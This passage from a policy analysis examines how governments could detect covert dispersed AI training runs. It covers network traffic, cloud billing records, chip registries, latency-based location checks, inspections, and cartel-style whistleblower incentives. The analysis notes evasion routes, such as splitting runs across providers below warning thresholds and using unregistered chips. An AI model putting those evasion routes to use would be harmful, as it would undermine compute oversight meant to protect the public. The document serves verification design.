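A dispersed run has to send data between sites, unlike a run in a single data center. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so inspectors would see how much data a site sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. The exchanges can also be infrequent. INTELLECT-1's nodes, for example, computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

Rahman calculates that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs less than 40 Mbit/s per node. In April 2026 the average American connection could download at 310 Mbit/s and upload at 57. The averages in China were 207 and 47, and a simulated run at those speeds needs 38 nodes instead of 34. An operator can also disguise the traffic without slowing the training. Rahman thinks more research is needed but that the problem seems to favor the evader.

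The comparison with average connections understates how unusual the traffic is, because households rarely use their full speed for long. A constant 40 Mbit/s adds up to over 400 gigabytes a day, which is a lot for a home but not for a business. The amount also depends on how the nodes combine their updates. If each node downloads the updates of all the others, as in Covenant-72B, a run with 20 nodes needs about 250 Mbit/s at every site, or 2.7 terabytes a day. Inspectors might therefore detect a careless operator from traffic, but they couldn't count on it.

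Governments could try to limit connection speeds instead. This would hurt an evader badly, but Rahman doubts that anyone could audit enough broadband customers to keep evaders from buying fast connections. Limiting everyone to speeds far below current ones would be politically unacceptable.

### Records at cloud companies

An operator who rents chips leaves records with the companies that own them. Ansari notes that cloud companies already track each customer's chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use, for billing and to detect fraud. Machine-learning software has used such data to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the training over several companies.

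Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarizes, want each company to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. An H100 that runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed needs about 700,000 hours to perform the $10^{24}$ FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 7 \times 10^{5} \text{ hours}.$$

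If every company issued a warning at a tenth of that, a customer who split the work equally among a dozen companies would not trigger one. The companies would have to pool their figures to detect this. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that the government run an information-sharing program to do so.

Pooled figures only help if cloud companies know which of their customers are connected. To find out, the companies would need to check identities, including who ultimately owns a customer's business, much as banks do. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Identity checks and billing records miss an operator that buys chips and installs them on its own premises, so they are much more useful against training runs on rented capacity than against runs on a single owner's hardware.

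### Counting the chips that already exist

Someone has to make, sell and ship every chip in a hidden training run. The UN policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways governments can use this supply chain. They can control the movement of AI hardware or have manufacturers change its design. Dispersing a run makes the first approach more promising, at least in principle, because it requires extra hardware, which means more purchases to notice.

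Governments would first need to know where the existing chips are. In July 2026, a team of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published "Plan A", a scenario that includes a count of these chips. In it, the United States and China agree to put all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the team considers the count feasible. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, most chips are in enormous data centers, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips.

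The remaining 1.5% would have been about 235,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, far more than the 544 needed for the simulated run that matches the EU's threshold.

A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise estimate from the team. If China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, which assumes a much larger world stock by then, the median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 20 times as many as in Rahman's largest run. This estimate does not account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The team says it has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions. But even 0.1% is too high for a treaty like MIRI's, since that share of the stock in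 December 2025 would have been enough for almost 29 runs with 34 nodes each.

Current estimates of national chip totals are too rough for inspectors to use in detecting hidden chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million. A 1% error in the Chinese figure would be 46,000 chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the question unanswered and estimates the total in two ways, by adding up every known source of chips and by working out how many China's AI models must require.

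Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Ten thousand H100s would be enough for 18 training runs of 34 nodes each. A smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then be sold, so Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled to China from evidence of diversion and checks it against a second estimate from evidence of resale. Inspectors couldn't use this estimate to find the buildings where the chips are kept.

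US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that they were already investigating, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Some trackers were as large as a smartphone. They were typically in the packaging, so they would probably stop being useful once somebody unpacked the servers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also published guidance to help companies spot illegal diversion.

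### Registering chips and checking where they are

After the initial count, governments could keep a registry in which owners report every chip they acquire, transfer or scrap. Rahman considers this especially effective against dispersed training, which needs extra hardware. But the registry would have to include chips in clusters below the registration threshold, or it would miss the sites that an evader uses. Dozens of new companies with 16 chips each might then attract attention.

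Owners can lie to a registry, so some researchers want the chips themselves to confirm their location. Brass and Aarne proposed a method in 2024 that Rahman describes. A server at a known place sends a chip a question that only this chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds proves that the chip is no farther away than

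$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply after ten milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 km. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. A cheat can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

Rahman expects such checks to let the authorities track down the nodes. The response delay alone would hardly be precise enough, because each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. It could show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in, so inspectors would still need the address from the registry. However, if many chips stopped answering at the same time, that would itself be a warning.

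The greater problem is that current chips don't have location checks, and manufacturers can't add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Chips without the checks could soon be a small share of the world's fast-growing stock of AI chips, but there would still be enough of them for many hidden runs until they wore out. Since the newer training methods can combine different types of chips, an operator could also use old, unregistered chips to supplement registered ones.

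Other proposals would have the chip restrict its own use. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless the authorities regularly renew its license. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. A fixed set probably would not block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, because DiLoCo was designed to work over slow connections, though Rahman thinks it would. To block it, the speed limit on communication outside the group would have to be below a few dozen megabits per second.

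A chip could also count its own operations. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for this, but they were built for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a perfect meter couldn't identify a hidden run on its own, since a chip that spends two years on lawful work may perform just as many operations. Inspectors would also have to find out which chips had worked together.

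### Following the money

Rahman argues that investigators can easily detect purchases on the necessary scale by private organizations in a market economy. Investigators already look for bank customers who split up their deposits, and could similarly audit organizations that seem to be buying undeclared chips.

This is convincing for the larger simulated runs, which need hardware worth between $441 million and $3.8 billion, but less so for the run that breaks the MIRI draft's ban with hardware worth $1.6 million. Universities, hospitals and film studios make purchases of that size without anyone suspecting a secret AI project. A government hiding its own project can also keep the spending out of accounts that foreign investigators could see.

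### Inspections at short notice

Once inspectors suspect a building, they need to get in before the owner can remove the evidence. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent for such challenge inspections. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to carry out up to 18 inspections each per year, and inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so Rahman's statement that the two countries conducted 18 a year from 2011 to 2022 is not quite right. The inspections also took place at facilities that the two countries had declared, whereas a hidden node would be in an undeclared building. According to Astral Codex Ten, the treaty was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026.

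Inspectors are more likely to find a training run by chance if it is spread across more sites. If they had a 1% chance per year of finding any given site, and the chances were independent, then within two years they would have a 4% chance of finding at least one site of a two-node run, about a 50% chance for a 34-node run, and an 87% chance for a 101-node run. The 1% is only an assumption for illustration.

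Finding one node might not end the run, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo allow training to continue without it. In the simulated 34-node run, the other 33 nodes would still have 97% of the computing power. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

Inspectors could still learn a lot from a single node. If it held a complete copy of the model, they could test how capable the model was, and the machine or its purchase records might lead them to other sites. They could also look for the operator. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* considers models spread over "an elastic pool of independently controlled compute", where there may be nobody who can switch the model off. A secret training run probably does have an operator, because someone has to organize it and wants the result. Arresting that person could disrupt the run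 more than seizing several nodes.

### How Rahman rates the measures

Rahman rated how well each measure would work against private evaders and against states, and how much it would burden everyone else. The table includes the measures that don't depend on an informant.

| Measure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
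| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one author's judgment, and they assume that governments have managed to introduce each measure. That is why limits on connection speed get a high rating against private evaders even though Rahman considers them infeasible. The registry's high rating also depends on location checks that installed chips can't perform, so a registry started today would probably do worse.

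No measure rates better than medium against a state. Rahman concedes that no single measure would defeat a determined government, but believes a combination, together with whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work, would make hidden runs detectable again. The simulator doesn't estimate the chance of detection, so this conclusion is much less certain than the estimates of cost and computing power.

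### How small a site can be

Much of the disagreement about dispersal comes from different assumptions about node size. Transformer reported that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz considered fears about decentralized training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could together supply the computing power for a leading model. Each site would still be too big to hide, and even if the sites could be hidden, connecting them would take huge amounts of optical fiber and conspicuous construction.

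This argument assumes that the sites are large and need fast links. Epoch AI proposed such sites, to be built near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. A 300-megawatt site would be as large as Colossus. The assumption is still reasonable for companies that want to train the most advanced models. It doesn't fit a 20-kilowatt node on an ordinary internet connection, which is enough for a run that would be illegal under the MIRI draft. Transformer itself warned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make dispersal easier and remove the need for large facilities and new fiber.

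In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball discussed proposed rules under which cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. He argued that such a rule gives anyone who wants to avoid it "precise instructions for how to do so", namely to split the run into parts that stay below the threshold at each facility. The article appeared shortly after the veto of California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53.

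Ball's argument works for parts of almost any size, since he imagined splitting training into anywhere from three or four parts to millions. Each part only has to be smaller than the threshold, so it can still be a large and visible data center. He therefore showed how a developer could escape a paperwork requirement, which is easier than escaping inspectors who are searching for it. He thought it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of personal devices, and he wasn't very worried that leading companies would hide their runs.

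He also listed several things nobody knew at the time, such as whether a run could use data centers with different owners or mix different types of chips. Later runs have shown that both are possible, at least on a modest scale, which helps evaders. INTELLECT-1 used machines from 30 providers, and Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo combined two generations of its chips.

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but not how many they need, so those with the most chips will stay ahead and export controls will remain useful. Their argument concerns the total number of chips, so it doesn't depend on the size of a node. This is a good reason to track chips instead of buildings. The argument is less relevant to a treaty with a low, fixed limit, because an evader can exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP with 32 H100s and doesn't need to catch up with the largest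 companies.

Designers of verification schemes tend to plan for small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that dispersing compute is cheap and that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of it more dangerous. They recommend combining several tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues, whose 2025 study Rahman draws on, propose six largely independent layers of verification to rule out both hidden data centers and large, decentralized collections of chips.

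Plan A instead accepts that some chips will stay hidden. It calculates that a country with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored projects would have far more chips and would keep advancing. The plan aims to achieve the agreement's goals within that time. Astral Codex Ten adds that if algorithms keep improving, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Anyone could then be hiding "a few scattered supercomputers", so an agreement could no longer work without trust between countries.

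The MIRI draft could tolerate fewer hidden chips than Plan A because it would cap legal training at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under Plan A, a secret project with a few hundred chips would fall further behind legal projects every year. Under the MIRI draft, the same project could train a stronger model than anyone could legally train, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

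## Whether larger groups are more likely to be exposed by a member

A member of a secret project can reveal it even if inspectors would never have found it. Larger groups are more likely to be exposed this way if all members are equally likely to talk and decide independently. These conditions may not hold, because organizers choose whom they trust and each member's decision may depend on what the others are likely to do.

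Much of the evidence comes from price-fixing cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since the 1990s, competition authorities have offered leniency to members who report their cartel, and economists have studied the results in real cases and in laboratory experiments.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose that $n$ informed participants each report the project with probability $q$ in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all of them stay silent is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of exposure is

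$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

For a project that lasts $T$ years, the exponent becomes $nT$. When $nq$ is small, $P$ is close to $nq$, so doubling the group roughly doubles the risk.

The table shows the chance of exposure within one year for three values of $q$. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated the two smaller values from conspiracies that came to light. The largest value, 1%, is only an illustration.

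| Informed participants | $q$ = 0.0004% | $q$ = 0.0245% | $q$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.24% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Depending on $q$, a group of 100 can be almost certain to avoid exposure for a year or more likely than not to be exposed. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some estimate of how likely each one is to report.

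The formula also rests on several assumptions. It counts only informed participants, so a driver who delivers a sealed crate doesn't add to $n$.

Members also may not decide independently. They might all share a strong loyalty to their country, or all fear the same boss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group of 100 is completely loyal and a 50% chance that each member has a 2% chance of reporting. Each member's average chance is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is only

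$$0.5 \times \left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right) \approx 43\%,$$

compared with 63% for independent members. Any uncertainty about $q$ that affects all members alike lowers the chance of exposure in this way, because an unusually disloyal group can only expose the project once.

It's also unclear whether $q$ stays the same as the group grows. An organizer who starts with the most trusted people will have to accept less reliable ones later, which raises the average $q$. But members of a large group may leave it to others to speak up, which would lower $q$. If $q$ fell in inverse proportion to group size, say as $0.1/n$, the chance of exposure would stay at about 10% a year for a group of any size.

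Finally, a report matters only if someone believes it and acts on it. If this happens with probability $b$, then $q$ in the formula becomes $bq$. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about unreliable forensic tests, and according to Grimes they ignored him. The problem became public in 1998. His first letter would have exposed it if he had sent it to someone willing to investigate.

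### An estimate from exposed conspiracies

Grimes wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or climate change, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. He treated leaks as rare random events. If $N$ people know the secret and each leaks it with probability $p$ per year, the chance of exposure within $t$ years is

$$L = 1 - e^{-\phi t}, \qquad \phi = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

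To estimate $p$, Grimes took three conspiracies that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting $L$ to 0.5 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{t}\right)^{1/N}.$$

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | $p$ per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | $4.09 \times 10^{-6}$ |
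| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | $4.20 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | $2.45 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, about four in a million, for his predictions. At that rate, a group of about 2,500 could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the FBI rate, which is 60 times as high, a group of only 42 would face the same risk.

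The biggest problem with these estimates is the number of people counted as conspirators. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although he thought that far fewer knew about PRISM, and for Tuskegee he used the current number of officers in the whole US Public Health Service. He did this deliberately, to make the conspirators look as reliable as possible. If only the 28 FBI agents who analyzed hair samples had known about the bad tests, $p$ would be about 0.4%, a thousand times his headline figure of four in a million. That is probably too high, since the problems extended to other parts of the laboratory. But his headline figure is a rate per employee, which could be far below the rate per informed participant.

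Selection bias may make Grimes's estimates too high, because all three conspiracies came to light and nobody can include the ones that never did. Grimes acknowledges this, but expects the inflated headcounts, which lower the estimates, to have a larger effect. Nobody can check whether he is right, so the figure is not a reliable lower bound for conspiracies in general.

A single leak is also very weak evidence of how often leaks happen. If a leak exposes a project after six years, the standard 95% range for its yearly leak rate runs from about 0.004 to 0.6, a factor of almost 150. This uncertainty adds to the doubts about who knew.

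The formula also has a flaw that matters only for huge groups. Grimes uses $\phi$ as the average number of leaks per year, but it's the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965, his formula gives 3.7 years until the risk of exposure reaches 95%. If each person acted independently, it would take about 1.8 years.

Grimes did correct another error. In the original paper, the chance that a conspiracy had ever been exposed could fall as its members died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces $\phi t$ with a sum over time, so that this chance can only rise. The three estimates of $p$ and the results for groups of constant size stayed the same.

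A follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a leak is just as likely in the tenth year as in the first. This assumption is doubtful for a project whose members might learn more over time, quarrel, or become afraid of arrest. The model also leaves out any incentives a government might offer members to talk.

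### What keeps a cartel together

Cartels can collapse without action by the authorities, because each member can gain by cheating on the others. The textbook model has $n$ equal firms that sell the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of $\pi$ per period, or $\pi/n$ each. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost $\pi$ for one period. The others then start a price war, which reduces every firm's profit to zero in all later periods.

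Firms care less about later profits than about immediate ones. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. A firm stays loyal if its share of all future cartel profits is worth at least as much as cheating once:

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \pi, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

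With two firms, the discount factor $\delta$ must be at least 0.5 for collusion to last. With ten, it must be at least 0.9, because a firm that cheats gets the whole profit for one period and gives up only a tenth of the profit in each later period. These thresholds correspond to interest rates of at most 100% per period for two firms and about 11% for ten.

How much this limits a cartel's size depends on the length of a period, which is the time the other firms take to notice and respond. If they need a year and money earns 10% a year, the condition holds for up to 11 firms. If they need only a month, it holds for more than 100. Cartels whose members can see each other's prices can therefore be much larger than the comparison between 0.5 and 0.9 suggests.

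### Leniency and the fear of being second

Antitrust leniency programs give immunity or a reduced fine to a cartel member that reports the cartel, usually only the first to do so. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo began the theoretical study of these programs in 2003. According to *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), this research shows that leniency can deter cartels very effectively if members can claim it before an investigation opens. It also shows that members can use the threat of reporting to punish those who break the cartel's agreement, which may help hold the cartel together.

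Leniency makes it safer for a firm to cheat on its cartel. A firm that undercuts its partners would otherwise still risk a fine for having colluded, but leniency lets it report the cartel when it cuts its price, so that only the others are fined.

It also gives members a reason to report even if they would prefer the secret to last. Let $V$ be what a member still expects to gain if the project continues, $F$ the penalty if somebody else reports first, and $r$ the chance that somebody else will. Reporting brings immunity but ends the project, so it is worth zero. The member stays silent if

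$$(1-r)V > rF, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{V}{V+F}.$$

Group size now matters because it affects $r$, and a small increase in size can make a stable group unstable. If the penalty is ten times as large as the remaining gain, a member should report once $r$ exceeds about 9%. Suppose each of the others has a chance $q$ of 1% of reporting. In a group of ten, $r$ is then 8.6%, so a member stays silent. In a group of 11, $r$ is 9.6%, so a member should report. Since all the other members can do the same calculation, $q$ won't stay at 1%, and the whole group may rush to report.

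Members confess only if they have some reason to worry about being caught. In a 2008 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, conspirators never confess if the authorities are unlikely to catch them, but all race to confess if the risk is high enough.

Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to go further and pay the first firm or manager who brings solid evidence of an undetected cartel. The government can fund this reward from the other members' fines. If each of $n$ members faced a fine of $F$ and the government passed on all the fines it collected, the first to report would receive $(n-1)F$, so the reward would grow with the size of the group. *An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs* (Hamaguchi and Kawagoe, 2005) reports that Spagnolo proved in earlier theoretical work that such rewards may deter collusion completely and at no cost.

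### Leniency and rewards in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues tested these ideas in 2007 with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. They played in anonymous pairs, with each player representing a firm. In each round, the two could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then each secretly chose a price from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both chose the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both chose 9. If they agreed on 9 but one player charged 7 instead, that player earned 296 and the other earned 20.

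Under one set of rules, cartels were legal. Under the others, an undetected cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered each round, and each member was then fined 200 points. Players could also report the cartel themselves. With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who alone reported paid nothing, and with rewards this player also received the partner's 200-point fine.

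The second and third columns of the table give the theoretical value of staying loyal and of cheating at the best moment, calculated from these payoffs and the 85% chance that a pair would stay together for another round. The calculation assumes that a cartel re-forms immediately after detection and that a cheated partner charges the competitive price from then on. The other columns show what the participants did.

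| Rules | Value of loyalty | Value of cheating | Rounds with a cartel | Cartels reported per round | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 1,200 | 863 | 96% | not possible | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 1,067 | 778 | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 1,067 | 863 | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Rewards | 1,067 | 1,063 | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

In theory, players always earned more by staying loyal to their partner, though barely more when reports were rewarded. In practice, leniency more than halved the share of rounds with a cartel. 70% of the players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel, compared with almost none when reporting brought no benefit. With rewards, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. Pairs could have shared the rewards by taking turns to report, but none did.

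Leniency prevented many conspiracies, but members of the cartels that formed anyway were probably more loyal than average. They undercut the agreed price 37% of the time, compared with 56% when cartels were legal. Bigoni and colleagues think players held back because they expected a long price war after a betrayal. Average prices under leniency were about the same as without any law.

Fear of being reported by a partner can be enough to deter people from forming a cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) report in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* that when members who reported their cartel could get leniency, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding them on their own. The players seemed to worry mainly that their partners would cheat and report.

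### Experiments on group size

In the best-known experiments on the number of firms, by Huck, Normann and Oechssler in 2004, participants chose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. Producing less keeps prices high for everyone, so low output is a sign of collusion. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Huck and his colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with four, and that later experiments mostly reproduced this.

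Practice doesn't seem to be enough for larger groups to sustain collusion. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

However, these experiments mainly measure how hard it is for people to coordinate, often without being allowed to talk. Members of a real conspiracy can agree on what to do, and whether one of them will then inform on the others is a separate question.

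Hamaguchi and Kawagoe tested this more directly with 112 students in Kyoto. They put 28 in pairs and 84 in groups of seven. The software made everyone collude, so members couldn't undercut each other and only had to decide each round whether to report. The full fine was 40 points, while a member who reported paid only 5.

Groups of seven broke up much more often than pairs. Hamaguchi and Kawagoe's fitted equation implies that, if only the first member to report received leniency, a member would report by the end of the third game in about 16% of pairs and 85% of groups of seven.

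The exposure formula predicts a smaller difference. A 16% chance for a pair implies that each member has about an 8% chance of reporting during the game. Seven independent members with the same chance would expose the group

$$1 - (1 - 0.081)^7 \approx 45\%$$

of the time, about half the actual rate. To reach 85%, each member must have had a chance of about 24%. Individual members of larger groups were thus around three times as likely to report.

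The payoffs may explain this. If no one else reported, a member could expect about 157 points from staying silent and 115 from reporting. But if someone else reported first, the silent member could expect only 80. Reporting was therefore the better choice once the chance that someone else would report exceeded about 55%. In a pair, the partner alone had to be that likely to report, whereas in a group of seven, a 12% chance for each of the six others was enough.

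This is the best evidence that $q$ can rise with group size, but it comes from a small experiment. All the pairs played in a single session, and the organizers could not choose members they trusted. The experiment also had no comparison without leniency, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to leniency.

The experiment produced little evidence that members raced to report first, since groups broke up about as often when everyone who reported got leniency as when only the first did. *Group size effects on cartel formation* (Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata, 2009) confirms both this result and the effect of group size, and adds that rewards for reporting had a large effect.

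### Cartels in practice

Researchers can't count undiscovered cartels, so they have to infer the effect of leniency from the ones that are discovered. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analyzed all US indictments and similar court filings over 20 years. The results are consistent with leniency both exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones. Steffen Brenner's comparable study of the 1996 European program found no significant increase in deterrence.

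Real firms seem slower to confess than the theory implies. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, studied 127 cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2014. Firms filed 54% of the 338 leniency applications after an investigation had begun. For the United States, Zhou cites an estimate of 80 to 90%. Successive applications in the same European cartel were 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of 16 weeks.

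The terms of a leniency offer affect how often members report. In 2002 the European Commission began to guarantee full immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel before an investigation. Until then, it had received an early application for leniency in 24% of the cartels it detected. Afterward the rate nearly tripled.

Leniency seems to depend on credible threats as well as generous terms. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, Powers names severe penalties, fear of detection and predictable enforcement as the essential conditions, and counts prison sentences for executives among the most severe penalties. A submission to the OECD explains that cartel members can't control the risk of outside detection by trusting each other, so raising that risk pressures them to defect.

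Even established leniency programs can lose applicants. The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) reports that applications in member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Fewer cartels may have existed, or their members may have become less willing to confess, and it isn't possible to tell which from the number of applications alone.

The evidence on the size of real cartels is less clear than the laboratory results. Hamaguchi and Kawagoe found an average of about six firms in 31 cartels that the European Union prosecuted between 1998 and 2003. Connor (2011) charted the number of firms in 653 cartels from 1990 to 2010, on a scale from two to 13, and noted that bid rigging, in which firms decide in advance which of them will win a contract, supports large numbers of firms.

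Much larger groups seem to have been common in Japan. Hamaguchi and Kawagoe report that Japan's competition authority took formal action against 5,798 firms in 279 cases between 1994 and 2003, or about 21 firms per case. Japan had no leniency program at the time, which may have helped these groups last.

Cartels can also last a long time. In *What determines cartel success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many studies and found an average duration of about five years. Durations tended to form two clusters, one of cartels that failed early and one of cartels that lasted. In successful cartels, executives often set policy while lower-level managers handle routine monitoring and negotiation. Dividing a secret project in a similar way might limit what each person could reveal.

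These figures can't show directly whether larger cartels are more likely to have an informer. They leave out undiscovered cartels, and organizers may keep a group small because they fear exposure. *Competition Policy and Cartel Size* (Bos and Harrington, 2014) shows in a theoretical model that enforcement makes the largest stable cartels smaller, because small firms that might have joined stay outside. If organizers only build large groups when they trust every member, large cartels could last as long as small ones, even though adding a random member to either would be dangerous.

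### How a shared training run differs from a cartel

Participants who knowingly share an illegal training run resemble cartel members in some ways. Each has evidence against the others, and a government could offer immunity to the first one who reports. In a partner run, where a closed group pools its machines, each partner would have reason to fear that another would report first.

But the condition $\delta \geq 1 - 1/n$ doesn't carry over, because compute owners can't gain by undercutting each other. A cartel member that lowers its price takes its partners' customers immediately. A compute owner is paid for the hours it supplies or gets a share in the finished model. It can withdraw its machines, but that doesn't give it anyone else's share. An owner who reports in return for leniency would be protected but would have no profit from cheating, so a reward might matter more than it does in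 a cartel.

If the government pays a reward of $R$ in addition to immunity, an owner stays silent as long as

$$(1-r)V - rF > R.$$

More participants increase $r$, the chance that somebody else exposes the run, but they don't necessarily reduce $V$, what the owner gains from staying silent. In a cartel, each new member takes a share of a fixed profit, leaving less for the others. In a training run, the rent for one server doesn't fall when the operator hires another server elsewhere. Partners can also each keep a complete copy of the model, though a copy may be worth less if many competitors have it too.

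$V$ depends on the type of owner. An owner that rents out machines can usually find another customer, so by reporting it loses only whatever the operator pays above the market price. This could be very little, unless the operator pays extra for silence. A partner that wants the model has much more to lose, because it can't buy one legally. An operator would therefore most want to keep the owners that rent out machines uninformed, since they have the least reason to stay loyal.

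The incentive to report also changes during a training run. A cartel pays its members from the start, while partners in a training run may get little until the model is nearly finished. They have more reason to stay silent as the run nears its end, because the reward is closer and there is less time for someone else to report. A hired owner who knows the purpose of the run has more reason to report as it goes on, because the remaining payments shrink while the penalty for past work does not.

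The experiment by Hamaguchi and Kawagoe is a better guide to shared training than most cartel studies because its participants, like partners in a training run, couldn't undercut each other. Most groups of seven still broke up. But the participants were strangers who knew they were in a group and knew its size. An operator could screen its partners and hide them from one another, and a partner who doesn't know how many others there are can't easily estimate $r$.

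It's also uncertain how well leniency would work when inspectors are unlikely to find small sites. It's encouraging that fear of being reported by a partner deterred cartels in the laboratory even without outside detection, but the participants played in pairs for small sums. Many firms applied for leniency only after an investigation had begun, which suggests that governments shouldn't rely on that fear alone.

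However, Zhou found that the start of an investigation increased leniency applications in other markets where some of the same firms were colluding, though it didn't make members of the investigated cartel apply any faster once other factors were taken into account. Among cartels with overlapping membership, 44% of applications came within half a year of a raid on a related cartel. If the same compute owners took part in several hidden training runs, the discovery of one might prompt them to report the others.

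## Who in a dispersed training run could report it

The chance that an insider reports a hidden training run depends on how many people know its purpose, what they could prove, what they would gain or lose, and whom they could safely tell. These factors differ greatly between a company that owns every site and a group of firms that share the work.

### Three informed people per node

Suppose each node has three informed participants, for example a buyer, a technician and an engineer. If each independently has a chance $q$ of reporting the run in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is again $1-(1-q)^n$, where $n$ is now three times the number of nodes. The table applies this formula to the node counts in Rahman's simulation. The last column uses the lowest rate that Grimes estimated from exposed conspiracies, about four in a million.

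| Nodes | Informed participants | $q$ = 1% | $q$ = 0.1% | $q$ = 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 21 | 19% | 2% | 0.009% |
| 34 | 102 | 64% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 101 | 303 | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 625 | 1,875 | over 99.9% | 85% | 0.8% |
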